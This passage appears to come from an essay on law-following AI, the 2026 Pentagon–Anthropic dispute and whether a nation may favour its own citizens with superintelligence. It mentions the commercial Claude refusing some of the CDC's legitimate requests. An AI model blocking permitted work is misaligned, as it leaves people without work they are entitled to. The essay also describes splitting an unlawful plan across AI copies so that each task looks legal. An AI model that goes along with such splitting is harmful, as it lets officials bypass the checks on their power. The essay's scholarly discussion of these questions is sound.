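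Supporters of binding AI to the law borrow the idea from the law of agency, which governs people who act on somebody else's behalf, such as employees and brokers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that an employee who commits a crime for an employer still has to answer for it. Otherwise employers could profit from crimes by getting other people to commit them. An employer with an obedient machine could escape that rule. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan apply the point to governments. They think governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving the agents government power.

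### What would the system have to recognise?

If a minister ordered an AI to arrange the arrest of 300 people, the AI would have to work out whether the minister had the authority, whether the warrants were genuine and which laws applied. A minister who expected a refusal could divide the job among several copies of the AI, asking one to find the addresses, another to hire buses and another to schedule guards. Each task is legal by itself, so the copies would catch the plan only if they could see each other's work or insisted on knowing what each task was for.

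Some laws also fit AI badly. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), many crimes depend on the offender's intent, which is hard to establish for an AI, and acts that are harmless when people do them may do damage at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer is allowed to note who walks past, but an AI could do this through every street camera in the country and record where everybody goes. That might break no law, because legislators never imagined it.

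American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and soldiers disobey at their own risk, unless the order is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. In 1973 a military appeals court upheld his conviction, on the principle that orders are no defence if a person of ordinary sense would know they were unlawful.

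An AI that knew every statute could apply a stricter test. Let *p* be the chance that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm from obeying an unlawful order, and *B* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Obeying has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, so the AI should refuse when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If obeying an unlawful order is nine times as bad as refusing a lawful one, the AI should refuse whenever *p*, the probability that the order is unlawful, is above 10%. This would make it refuse many lawful orders, so it needs the option of waiting and asking a judge. If waiting is a fifth as bad as refusing a lawful order, the AI should obey when *p* is below about 2%, refuse when it is above 80%, and ask a judge in between. When a missile is already in flight, the AI can't wait for a judge and has to decide from its own estimate of *p*.

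These numbers are only an illustration, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered. The proceedings of a workshop on law-following AI describe it as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

### Whose reading of the law?

The easiest arrangement is for the AI to accept the government's interpretation of the law. In February 2025 President Trump ordered that he and the attorney general would provide the authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch. An AI that followed their interpretations would be bound to officeholders. Government lawyers can also approve what officials want to do. In 2002 the Justice Department advised that waterboarding prisoners would not be torture, and it withdrew its main opinion two years later.

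The AI could instead predict how a court would rule. Its developers could test it by comparing its predictions with judgments made after its training. But many government acts never reach a court, because they are secret or because nobody has the right to sue, so the AI's prediction would often be final. A workable system would probably follow court rulings where they exist, predict them where they don't, and take doubtful cases to a judge on call. The United States already has a court that considers surveillance applications in secret and at short notice.

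Soldiers disagree with one another, so some will usually refuse an illegal order. Copies of one AI would probably all interpret the order the same way. They would all refuse to take part in a coup if they interpreted the order correctly, but none would refuse if they were wrong or somebody had tampered with their training.

### What the published specifications say

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written limits on the use of power into their specifications, and neither relies on the law alone. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Claude must refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, singles out that clause as striking. The constitution also has a short list of things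 Claude must never do, which includes helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can check them, and whether they act openly. By this standard, a seizure of power could be illegitimate even if a compliant parliament had made it legal.

Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so how far these clauses apply to Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, is unclear. Anthropic also admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

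The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the company will not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It also instructs the models to comply with applicable laws. But *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so they are designed to follow instructions, within limits.

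OpenAI has separate principles for national security partnerships with government customers. It commits to uses that strengthen democratic governance, avoid concentrating power, and keep appropriate human judgement and accountability. It also offers to help oversight bodies understand the technology well enough to scrutinise how agencies use it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for refusing to lift limits of this kind on its AI model, Claude. Most of the facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a top-secret clearance and, from July 2025, a Pentagon contract. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and assist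 offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these terms technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

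On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, since the second treats the company as essential to national security.

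Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

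The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which different courts review, so Anthropic brought two cases.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: refusal to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
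| Position in late November | Anthropic's win was still in effect at the last report, in September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing is undecided |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. She also found that they had denied the company due process and misused the statute. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

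The Washington judges emphasised different facts. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement in wartime, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the statute depends on what Anthropic does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"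 as a supply chain risk, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying it. On 20 November Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for war activities. But the armed forces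 had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The Pentagon never claimed a right to use Claude illegally, so a perfectly law-following AI would have met its stated demand. The two restrictions mattered because the law might allow what they forbade. But the September ruling is a problem for law-following AI too. If a supplier's model refused an order that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could apparently use the same reasoning to exclude the supplier. Few companies would risk that unless Congress required every supplier to build models that refuse illegal orders.

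### Can rulers change the law?

A ruler who controls the legislature could legalise whatever the AI would otherwise refuse to do. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament's consent, and an AI that followed German statutes would then have followed the laws the cabinet made.

Changing the law takes time, usually happens in public, and needs the votes of legislators who may lose power as a result. Constitutions are even harder to amend. Someone planning to seize the capital overnight would have none of these votes, so law-following AI protects best against a sudden coup and less well against gradual legal changes like Venezuela's.

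Designers could make the protection last longer by choosing which laws the system must follow. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online essay, defines a law-following AI as one that complies with "some defined set" of human-made rules, not with every law. The set could include free elections and the right to a trial, in a form that no ordinary majority could alter. Somebody would still have to choose and guard the set, and a democratic majority would find it hard to correct a mistake in it.

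### What would foreigners gain?

An AI that followed American surveillance law perfectly could still spy on much of the world, because that law mainly protects Americans. Anthropic's restriction covered only mass surveillance of Americans, so even the company's stand against the Pentagon did little to protect anyone else's privacy.

Foreigners have more protection in war. The Geneva Conventions prohibit attacks on civilians, and American law makes serious breaches a crime, so a law-following AI should refuse to massacre a foreign village. A state could also add human rights treaties to the rules its AI must follow. Outside those prohibitions, the law leaves a government wide freedom to favour its own citizens or help everyone. A law-following AI could therefore have a national mandate. Binding the AI to the law does more to stop officials from taking control of it for themselves than to make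 it fair to outsiders.

### Who authorised the company?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people would decide the fate of their forces, "not unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that operations depend on.

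Some critics who don't object to Anthropic's aims share the concern. The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* points out that soldiers and professionals who refuse orders answer to a court or a licensing body, but nobody can punish Claude or take away its licence. An article in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and sells the model. Thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic's constitution doesn't identify who must approve changes to it.

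Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company which states its terms openly has no veto as long as the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning of the opposite danger, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The defenders' reply is good while several companies make comparable models. If only one company had superintelligence, the government couldn't go elsewhere, and the company's terms would work like laws that nobody had voted for. Law-following AI has an advantage here over limits set by a company, because a legislature could write the limits and courts could interpret them.

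### Would refusals lose wars?

A state whose AI stops to ask a judge might lose to one whose AI doesn't. At the hearing in May, Katsas raised the more general worry that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

States that forbid their soldiers to commit war crimes have already accepted that some orders will be refused. The main added drawback of law-following AI is that it may refuse lawful orders by mistake. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency's suppliers to fix this. During an epidemic or a battle, a delay like that could lead to deaths. Testing would catch many such errors, since the Pentagon evaluates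 each Claude model before use and a deployed model doesn't change by itself. But testers can't imagine every situation.

According to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026), Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. They were arguing for Anthropic's side, and the claim has not yet been tested in a war.

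A state could reduce the military disadvantage of a system that can refuse orders by letting a named commander override a refusal in combat abroad and take legal responsibility for the result. It would allow no override against its own population, so citizens would keep the protection they most need, which is against a coup. Foreigners would lose much of their protection in wartime, when rushed commanders are most likely to give illegal orders.

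## May a nation favour its own people with a system that affects everyone?

The law leaves a government largely free to favour its own citizens, so whether it may do so with a superintelligence is mainly a moral question. Most people think they owe more to some people than to others. They feed their own children before a stranger's, for example, and keep promises to the people they made them to. In philosophy, duties owed only to particular people are called special duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists friends, relatives, colleagues and fellow citizens among the people to whom we have such duties, according to common sense. Fellow citizens differ from the others because nearly all of them are strangers to one another.

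### Why might compatriots come first?

The political theorist David Miller has defended duties to compatriots since the 1980s. In *On Nationality* (1995), he argued that a nation is an ethical community whose members share a history and a public culture and recognise duties to one another. In *Justice for Earthlings* (2013), he argued that principles of justice always arise from particular social contexts, so justice between countries differs from justice within one.

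Samuel Scheffler argues in *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001) that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means giving the other person's needs extra weight. Someone who claimed to value a friendship but treated the friend's troubles exactly like a stranger's would not value it. Scheffler calls the resulting obligations associative duties. If citizens have good reason to value their shared political life, they have some reason to give each other's needs extra weight.

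Scheffler also describes a serious objection. When rich people form a group and owe each other more, outsiders lose twice, because they miss the benefits of belonging and their claims on the members now rank lower. A nation with the only superintelligence might be the richest group in history, so the objection would be unusually strong in its case.

### A way of dividing up duties owed to everyone

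Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, noticed that states must treat foreigners better than citizens in several ways. He used international law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. A state may draft its citizens into the army but generally not foreigners. It may dam a river even if this harms its own people downstream, but not if the river flows into another country. American law at the time capped nuclear power companies' liability at $560 million, but if a meltdown near Detroit had contaminated Canada, the United States could not have applied the cap to Canadian victims.

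Several of these examples concern harm. A state owes its citizens more help than it owes foreigners, but it has no more freedom to harm foreigners than to harm its citizens, and sometimes has less.

One explanation for why a nation may favour its own people is that it is a club for mutual benefit, whose members make sacrifices because they gain overall. Goodin rejects this because it implies that a nation should expel anyone who contributes nothing, including people born with severe disabilities. If superintelligent machines did all the work, his objection would apply far more broadly. Hardly any citizen would contribute, and the theory would give a nation no reason to look after its own people.

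Goodin instead sees special duties as general duties that people have divided among themselves. If hundreds of people on a beach all plunge in to save a drowning swimmer, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to the swimmer. Hospital patients likewise do better with one doctor each than with a few minutes from every doctor. Goodin argues that national boundaries assign each state a share of the duties that everyone owes to everyone.

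On this view, the priority of compatriots is real but derives entirely from duties to humanity, so those duties can override it. It also depends on everyone having a competent protector. If a state cannot or will not protect someone, that person becomes the responsibility of all other states, and Goodin thinks it wrong for states to press their own citizens' claims strongly against such a person.

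Goodin had refugees in mind, but his condition that everyone have a state able to protect them could fail for most of the world if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage. Its superintelligence might disarm other governments or ruin the industries they tax, leaving them unable to protect their citizens. By Goodin's reasoning, the builder would have to take responsibility for those citizens itself or leave their governments strong enough to do it.

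Superintelligence also weakens one of Goodin's reasons for dividing the work. He says that nobody can handle enough information about a great many cases at once, which is a good reason for a doctor to have a limited list of patients. A superintelligence might be able to keep track of everyone on Earth. But Goodin also says that some processes, such as trials, work only if each person has an advocate. That reason would still hold, and it favours a world where every nation has a capable AI to represent it over one where only a single nation does.

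### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans hold that everyone's interests matter equally, wherever they live. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He thought distance makes no moral difference, so the rich ought to give far more to poor people abroad. In *One World* (2002) he responded to the argument that it is efficient for each state to look after its own citizens. States may be good at this, he argued, but money achieves much more in poor countries, so keeping it in rich ones is inefficient.

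Economists often assume that a given percentage rise in income does everyone the same amount of good. On that assumption, an extra dollar does 60 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $60,000. If the poorer person is a foreigner and the richer one a citizen, a government that gave the dollar to its citizen would count that citizen's interests at least 60 times as heavily as the foreigner's. Few defenders of special duties to fellow citizens would openly endorse such a weight.

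In her 1994 essay "Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism", Martha Nussbaum called nationality an accident of birth and urged people to give their first allegiance to humanity. She did not want parents to divide their attention equally among all the world's children. Children do better when particular adults look after them, an argument close to Goodin's, and parents can give this care without believing that their own children are worth more. In later work she defended some forms of patriotism.

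Miller could reply that nobody chooses their parents, but duties to parents are real. That is a good answer to the claim that an accident of birth can't create a duty, but it doesn't show how large the duty is. Neither side thinks that foreigners count for nothing or that governments should ignore their own citizens' special needs. They disagree about how much extra weight citizens should get, and whether that extra weight needs a justification that foreigners could accept.

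The American political philosopher John Rawls thought it unjust for luck, such as the class a person is born into, to determine how well people live, but he applied his principle of fair shares only within a country. Critics objected that citizenship is also luck, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* explains. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel have tried to defend Rawls's limit by appealing to the coercion that states exercise over their own citizens.

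### The argument from coercion

Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, accepts that everyone has equal moral worth, and argues that states may still owe their citizens something they don't owe to foreigners. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, rejects that conclusion but sets out the argument precisely. In outline:

1. Coercion takes away a person's options and subjects them to someone else's will, so it conflicts with autonomy, the ability to have some control over one's own life.
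2. People can't do without state coercion, because nobody can carry out plans without enforceable laws. The state must therefore justify its coercion to each person it coerces.
3. To do so, it must care how well off each of them is compared with the others.
4. A state continuously coerces its own citizens but not foreigners.
5. Therefore it owes this comparative concern to its citizens and not to foreigners.

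Nagel's "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) argues that everybody has basic human rights and some claim to relief from extreme need, but that people can demand fair shares only from those who share a state with them. The teaching notes in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) explain that citizens have a "dual role", because they must obey the law and the state also makes it in their name. Nagel thinks this role gives rise to the special objection to arbitrary inequality. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in their reply *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, summarise his view as being that there is no global justice, in the sense of fair shares, because there is no world state.

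Suppose one nation's superintelligence taxed and policed the whole world and made its laws. Step 4 would then be false, and steps 1 to 3 would apply to everyone on Earth. The ruling nation would have to care how Nigerians fared compared with its own citizens. Under this theory, it would be wrong for a state that ruled the world to put its own citizens first, though an ordinary state may.

This extension is better supported than Blake's own conclusion. As Abizadeh points out, steps 1 to 3 show at most that coercion is enough to create a duty of comparative concern. To conclude that states don't owe foreigners this concern, Blake must also show that nothing else creates the duty. The case against a world-ruling state that favours its citizens depends only on the claim that coercion is enough.

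Nagel's version may exempt a conqueror from the demands of justice, because a government that ruled foreigners purely by force, without claiming to act in their name or asking them to accept its laws, would not meet his extra condition. Abizadeh calls this perverse, since a tyrant could avoid those demands by relying on force alone. Nagel answers that even colonial governments expected their subjects to uphold the law and claimed to serve their interests, so in a sense they ruled in their subjects' name.

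That answer is weaker for rule by a superintelligence, which might need nobody's cooperation, whereas colonial governments needed local clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. Nagel could still condemn such rule as a violation of human rights, but apparently not because the conquered had less than their conquerors. He did expect global justice, if it ever came, to begin with powerful, illegitimate global institutions, which people could then reform by holding them to standards of justice.

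### What if the system only defends its own state?

A system that shoots down missiles and blocks hackers does not tax or govern anyone abroad. On Blake's theory, the nation that owns it would therefore have no duty of equal concern to foreigners and could give the gains to its own citizens. But a defensive system might still coerce foreigners in ways that are easy to overlook.

Abizadeh argues that every state already favours its own people with a system that affects everyone, because it uses force at its borders against people who want to enter. Blake replies that excluding people is a different kind of coercion and needs a different justification. Abizadeh answers that exclusion affects people's lives profoundly, since some sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross borders. States mostly control foreigners by executive decision and not under a full legal system, but this does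 not excuse them, because the lack of legal protection makes foreigners' position worse. A superintelligence might stop everyone who now gets past the guards.

The owner might also decide that it was safe only if no other state built a superintelligence. It could then inspect foreign laboratories and sabotage any that refused inspection, in effect enforcing one law on the whole world. Even then, it would not obviously owe foreigners the same concern as its own citizens in everything. But it would at least have to justify that law to the people it bound, perhaps by giving them a share of what they were forbidden to build.

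Finally, a state might be able to disarm everyone else but choose not to. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, just as a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By that standard, the state would dominate other nations as soon as it had this ability. Blake's theory concerns actual coercion, so it would apply only when the state used the ability or threatened to.

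| What the system does to foreigners | Would Blake's theory require equal concern for them? | Would Nagel's? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts their missiles and cyberattacks | No | No |
| Stops them from crossing the border | Blake thinks not, Abizadeh thinks so | No |
| Stops their governments from building a rival system | Perhaps, as far as that rule is concerned | Only if it asks them to accept the rule |
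| Governs them and expects obedience | Yes | Yes |
| Controls them by force and asks for nothing | Yes | Apparently not |

Some philosophers would put "yes" in every row. In *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality*, a reply to Blake, Simon Caney thinks it unjust that some people have far better opportunities than others, whether or not they live under the same coercive state. If he is right, even the owner of a purely defensive system should care about the inequality it creates.

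### Who should have a say?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This goes beyond equal concern, which a kind dictator could give everyone. Goodin defended a broad version of the principle in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). A group can't vote on who belongs to it without first deciding who may take part in that vote. It also can't simply include the people the result affects, because the result depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the electorate should include everyone whom any possible option might affect, which for important decisions could be almost everybody.

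Giving a vote to everyone a decision affects looks absurd for a town's parking rules, but much less so for a decision to start an intelligence explosion, which might change the life of every person alive. One objection is that people with a trivial stake would get the same vote as people with a large one. Another is that many foreigners live in countries without free elections, so their rulers would in practice vote on their behalf.

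A narrower rule gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. Abizadeh used such a rule in 2008 to argue that a state can't democratically justify its border controls by consulting only its own citizens. Applied to superintelligence, it would give foreigners a voice in how a system treats them at the border or governs them abroad, but not in how the builder spends its profits at home. Payments alone would satisfy neither rule, because both call for sharing power, for example by including foreign members on the body that amends the model specification.

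### Bostrom's common good principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One of his reasons is that everybody bears the risk, so everybody should share in the gains.

If a project by the United States had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 400 million, of whom about 17 million would be Americans. An American government that weighed only the danger to its own citizens would ignore 96% of the expected deaths. This argument doesn't assume that the system would create a world government or rule by force, so it applies even to a system designed purely for defence. The builder might reply that other countries' projects expose it to similar risks, but most countries have no such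 project.

The principle allows the builder to profit. Bostrom suggested that a company could promise to share only its profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year. Because profits that large are unlikely, the promise would cost the company little when it was made. A state could make a similar pledge, but whether it would depends on its incentives.

The principle rules out building superintelligence to dominate other countries, but it is much vaguer about how the gains should be divided. A nation that kept 99% of the gains and spread the rest across the world might say that it had benefited all humanity, and nothing in the principle's wording clearly contradicts that. The reference to widely shared ideals helps a little, since few moral traditions would call that division fair.

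### Are a hundred million people nearly as good as eight billion?

MacAskill and Hadshar estimate that representing a hundred million people instead of one ruler is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while widening a democratic coalition to all of humanity is a gain of only one.

They count from two different starting points. From a hundred million to eight billion is 1.9 orders of magnitude, and it is only one if the coalition already represents hundreds of millions. The eight countries they consider most likely to join are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have about 750 million people, which gives a consistent comparison:

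| Measure | From one ruler to the eight countries | From the eight countries to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increases | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| People added | 750 million | 7.25 billion |
| Share of the whole gain, counting tenfold increases | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the whole gain, counting people | 9% | 91% |

On this count, every tenfold increase in the coalition's size is equally valuable, so expanding a dictatorship to a council of ten would be as valuable as expanding the coalition from 800 million people to all eight billion. Anyone who thinks each excluded person has an equal complaint would have to reject that.

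MacAskill and Hadshar's argument for involving more countries rests on moral diversity, not on how many people could complain. They say that more moral views make it more likely that some decision-makers are thoughtful and that the others will compromise with them. They add that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, who would have no vote whether one country or several were in charge.

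Diversity grows more slowly than population, but a logarithm isn't clearly the right way to measure it. If 1% of humanity holds some moral view, a random group of 1,000 people will almost certainly include someone who holds it (the chance of missing it is about 1 in 23,000). By that measure, nearly all the gain would come long before the group reached a hundred million people, and counting all eight orders of magnitude equally would greatly exaggerate the gain from the later ones.

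The eight countries aren't a random sample, though. Muslims make up roughly a quarter of the world's people but 2 or 3% of the people in those countries, and Hindus make up an even smaller share there. Whole traditions would have very little influence in the coalition, so including other countries might add more diversity than the logarithm implies. The influence of those traditions could grow even more than diversity does, since a view held by one voter in a hundred rarely wins a vote.

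They also argue that global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian, since support for strong-leader or military rule is 64% across 24 countries but 31% in the likely members. The figures evidently come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), based on interviews with about 31,000 adults in 2023. Pew counted anyone who approved of either military rule or a leader free from interference by parliament and the courts.

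Pew's figure for all 24 countries is also 31%, but that is the median across countries. MacAskill and Hadshar's 64% is probably an average weighted by population. India would strongly affect such an average, because it has about 40% of the 24 countries' people and 85% of Indians approved of at least one of the two systems. The choice of average matters because their proposal would give countries fixed, weighted votes, and the weights would decide how much influence Indian opinion had. The United States is close to the median, at 32% according to the Sri Lankan outlet Counterpoint.

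Approving of a strong leader in a survey is also different from voting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, at most 1% in any country suggested replacing it. In 1977 Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi's government after it had suspended civil liberties. Survey support for a strong leader is some reason to worry about a global electorate, but it is no reason to discount anyone's interests.

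### Partiality with limits

Many people who defend giving priority to compatriots also accept that everyone is owed a minimum. Miller thinks all people have a claim to a global minimum, and Nagel thinks extreme need creates duties across borders. A nation that built a superintelligence could therefore guarantee everyone's basic needs first, then use what remained to favour its own citizens.

The guarantee might cost little compared with the gains. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them the full $3 every day would cost about $880 billion a year, not counting delivery. If superintelligence raised the builder's annual income by $10 trillion, about a third of current American output, the payments would take 9% of the increase. A nation's special duties to its citizens could hardly justify refusing, since they don't require it to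 let strangers go hungry so that citizens can have slightly more luxury.

However, a minimum income doesn't protect people from domination. The nation that provides it could still rule everyone, and could threaten to stop the payments whenever another country disobeyed.

A different compromise lets a nation favour its own people when sharing gains but not when using force. The system's model specification could forbid conquest, sabotage and attacks on civilians, whoever the victims were, but allow the state to spend the income from the system on its own citizens. This fits Goodin's observation that states must be at least as careful about harming foreigners as about harming their own people. It also fits the ordinary belief that parents may buy their children better toys but may not steal them.

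The hard cases arise when withholding a benefit works like force. Suppose the system invents a cure and the government refuses to sell it to a country that won't sign a treaty. If that country is no worse off than before the system existed, the government has only withheld help. But if the system destroyed the exports that paid for the country's hospitals, the refusal adds to a harm the government helped cause. In that case, the government would owe compensation before it could claim the gains for its own citizens, much as the American nuclear industry would have owed full damages to Canadians.

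Officials may also have legal duties to their own citizens that complicate such a compromise. Morally, though, the case for partiality is strongest while other countries can still protect their people and refuse the builder's demands. On Blake's theory, a government that conquered another people would owe them the same concern it owes its own citizens, so a government that wants to keep favouring its citizens has a reason not to conquer anyone.

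## Do officials' legal duties rule out a mandate for all humanity?

No general rule of American law obliges officials to put citizens first in every decision. An official who accepts every moral limit on favouring compatriots could still believe that the law requires it, because Americans elect the government and pay for it. Officials do have specific duties to defend the country, and they may spend only what Congress gives them, for the purposes Congress chooses. But the law is much stricter about who may adopt a mandate for all humanity than about whether the country may have one.

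### What the oath and the Constitution require

American presidents swear to "faithfully execute the Office of President" and to defend the Constitution. Other federal officials swear to support and defend the Constitution and to discharge their duties faithfully. None of them swears to prefer Americans to other people. The preamble lists securing liberty for "ourselves and our Posterity" among the Constitution's purposes, but courts don't treat the preamble as a source of legal duties.

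Citizens can't usually demand the government's help as a constitutional right either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers left a four-year-old boy with his father despite repeated signs of abuse, and the father beat him, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled that the county had not violated the Constitution, which mainly limits what officials do to people. Since the Constitution doesn't usually require the state to rescue citizens at all, it hardly requires the state to rescue them before foreigners.

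Defence is the main exception. Article IV requires the United States to protect every state against invasion. If a specification gave everyone's interests equal weight in every matter, the system might let an invader keep Alaska because more people would gain than lose. Officials who approved such a specification would breach that duty. They could avoid the conflict by instructing the system to defend the country's territory and to weigh everyone's interests equally in other matters.

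The president must also "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The Heritage Foundation traces this duty back to Magna Carta, and in 1689 the English Bill of Rights denied that the king could suspend laws without Parliament's consent. Mortenson's *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* argues, from a survey of eighteenth-century books, that "executive power" meant only the power to carry out rules made by some other authority. If so, whom an American system should serve depends first on the laws Congress has passed. Many lawyers instead think the phrase gives presidents broad authority over national security and foreign affairs, which would let a president decide more alone, whether in favour of Americans or of everyone.

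Congress's strongest control is over money. Nobody may draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and Congress may tax and spend for the "general Welfare of the United States". In 1794 James Madison objected to a proposal to spend $15,000 on refugees from the revolution in what is now Haiti, because he could not find the article of the Constitution that allowed Congress to spend its constituents' money on benevolence. Congress approved the relief anyway, and in 1812 Madison, as president, signed a law that sent $50,000 worth of food to earthquake survivors in Venezuela. The Supreme Court held in 1937 that Congress decides what serves the general welfare unless its choice is clearly wrong, and Congress has funded large foreign aid programmes since the 1940s.

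### Is a public office a kind of trust?

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to use power held on other people's behalf for their benefit. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance may not give part of it to famine relief unless the terms of the trust allow it. If officials were trustees for the American people in this strict sense, a mandate to serve all humanity would look like the same kind of breach.

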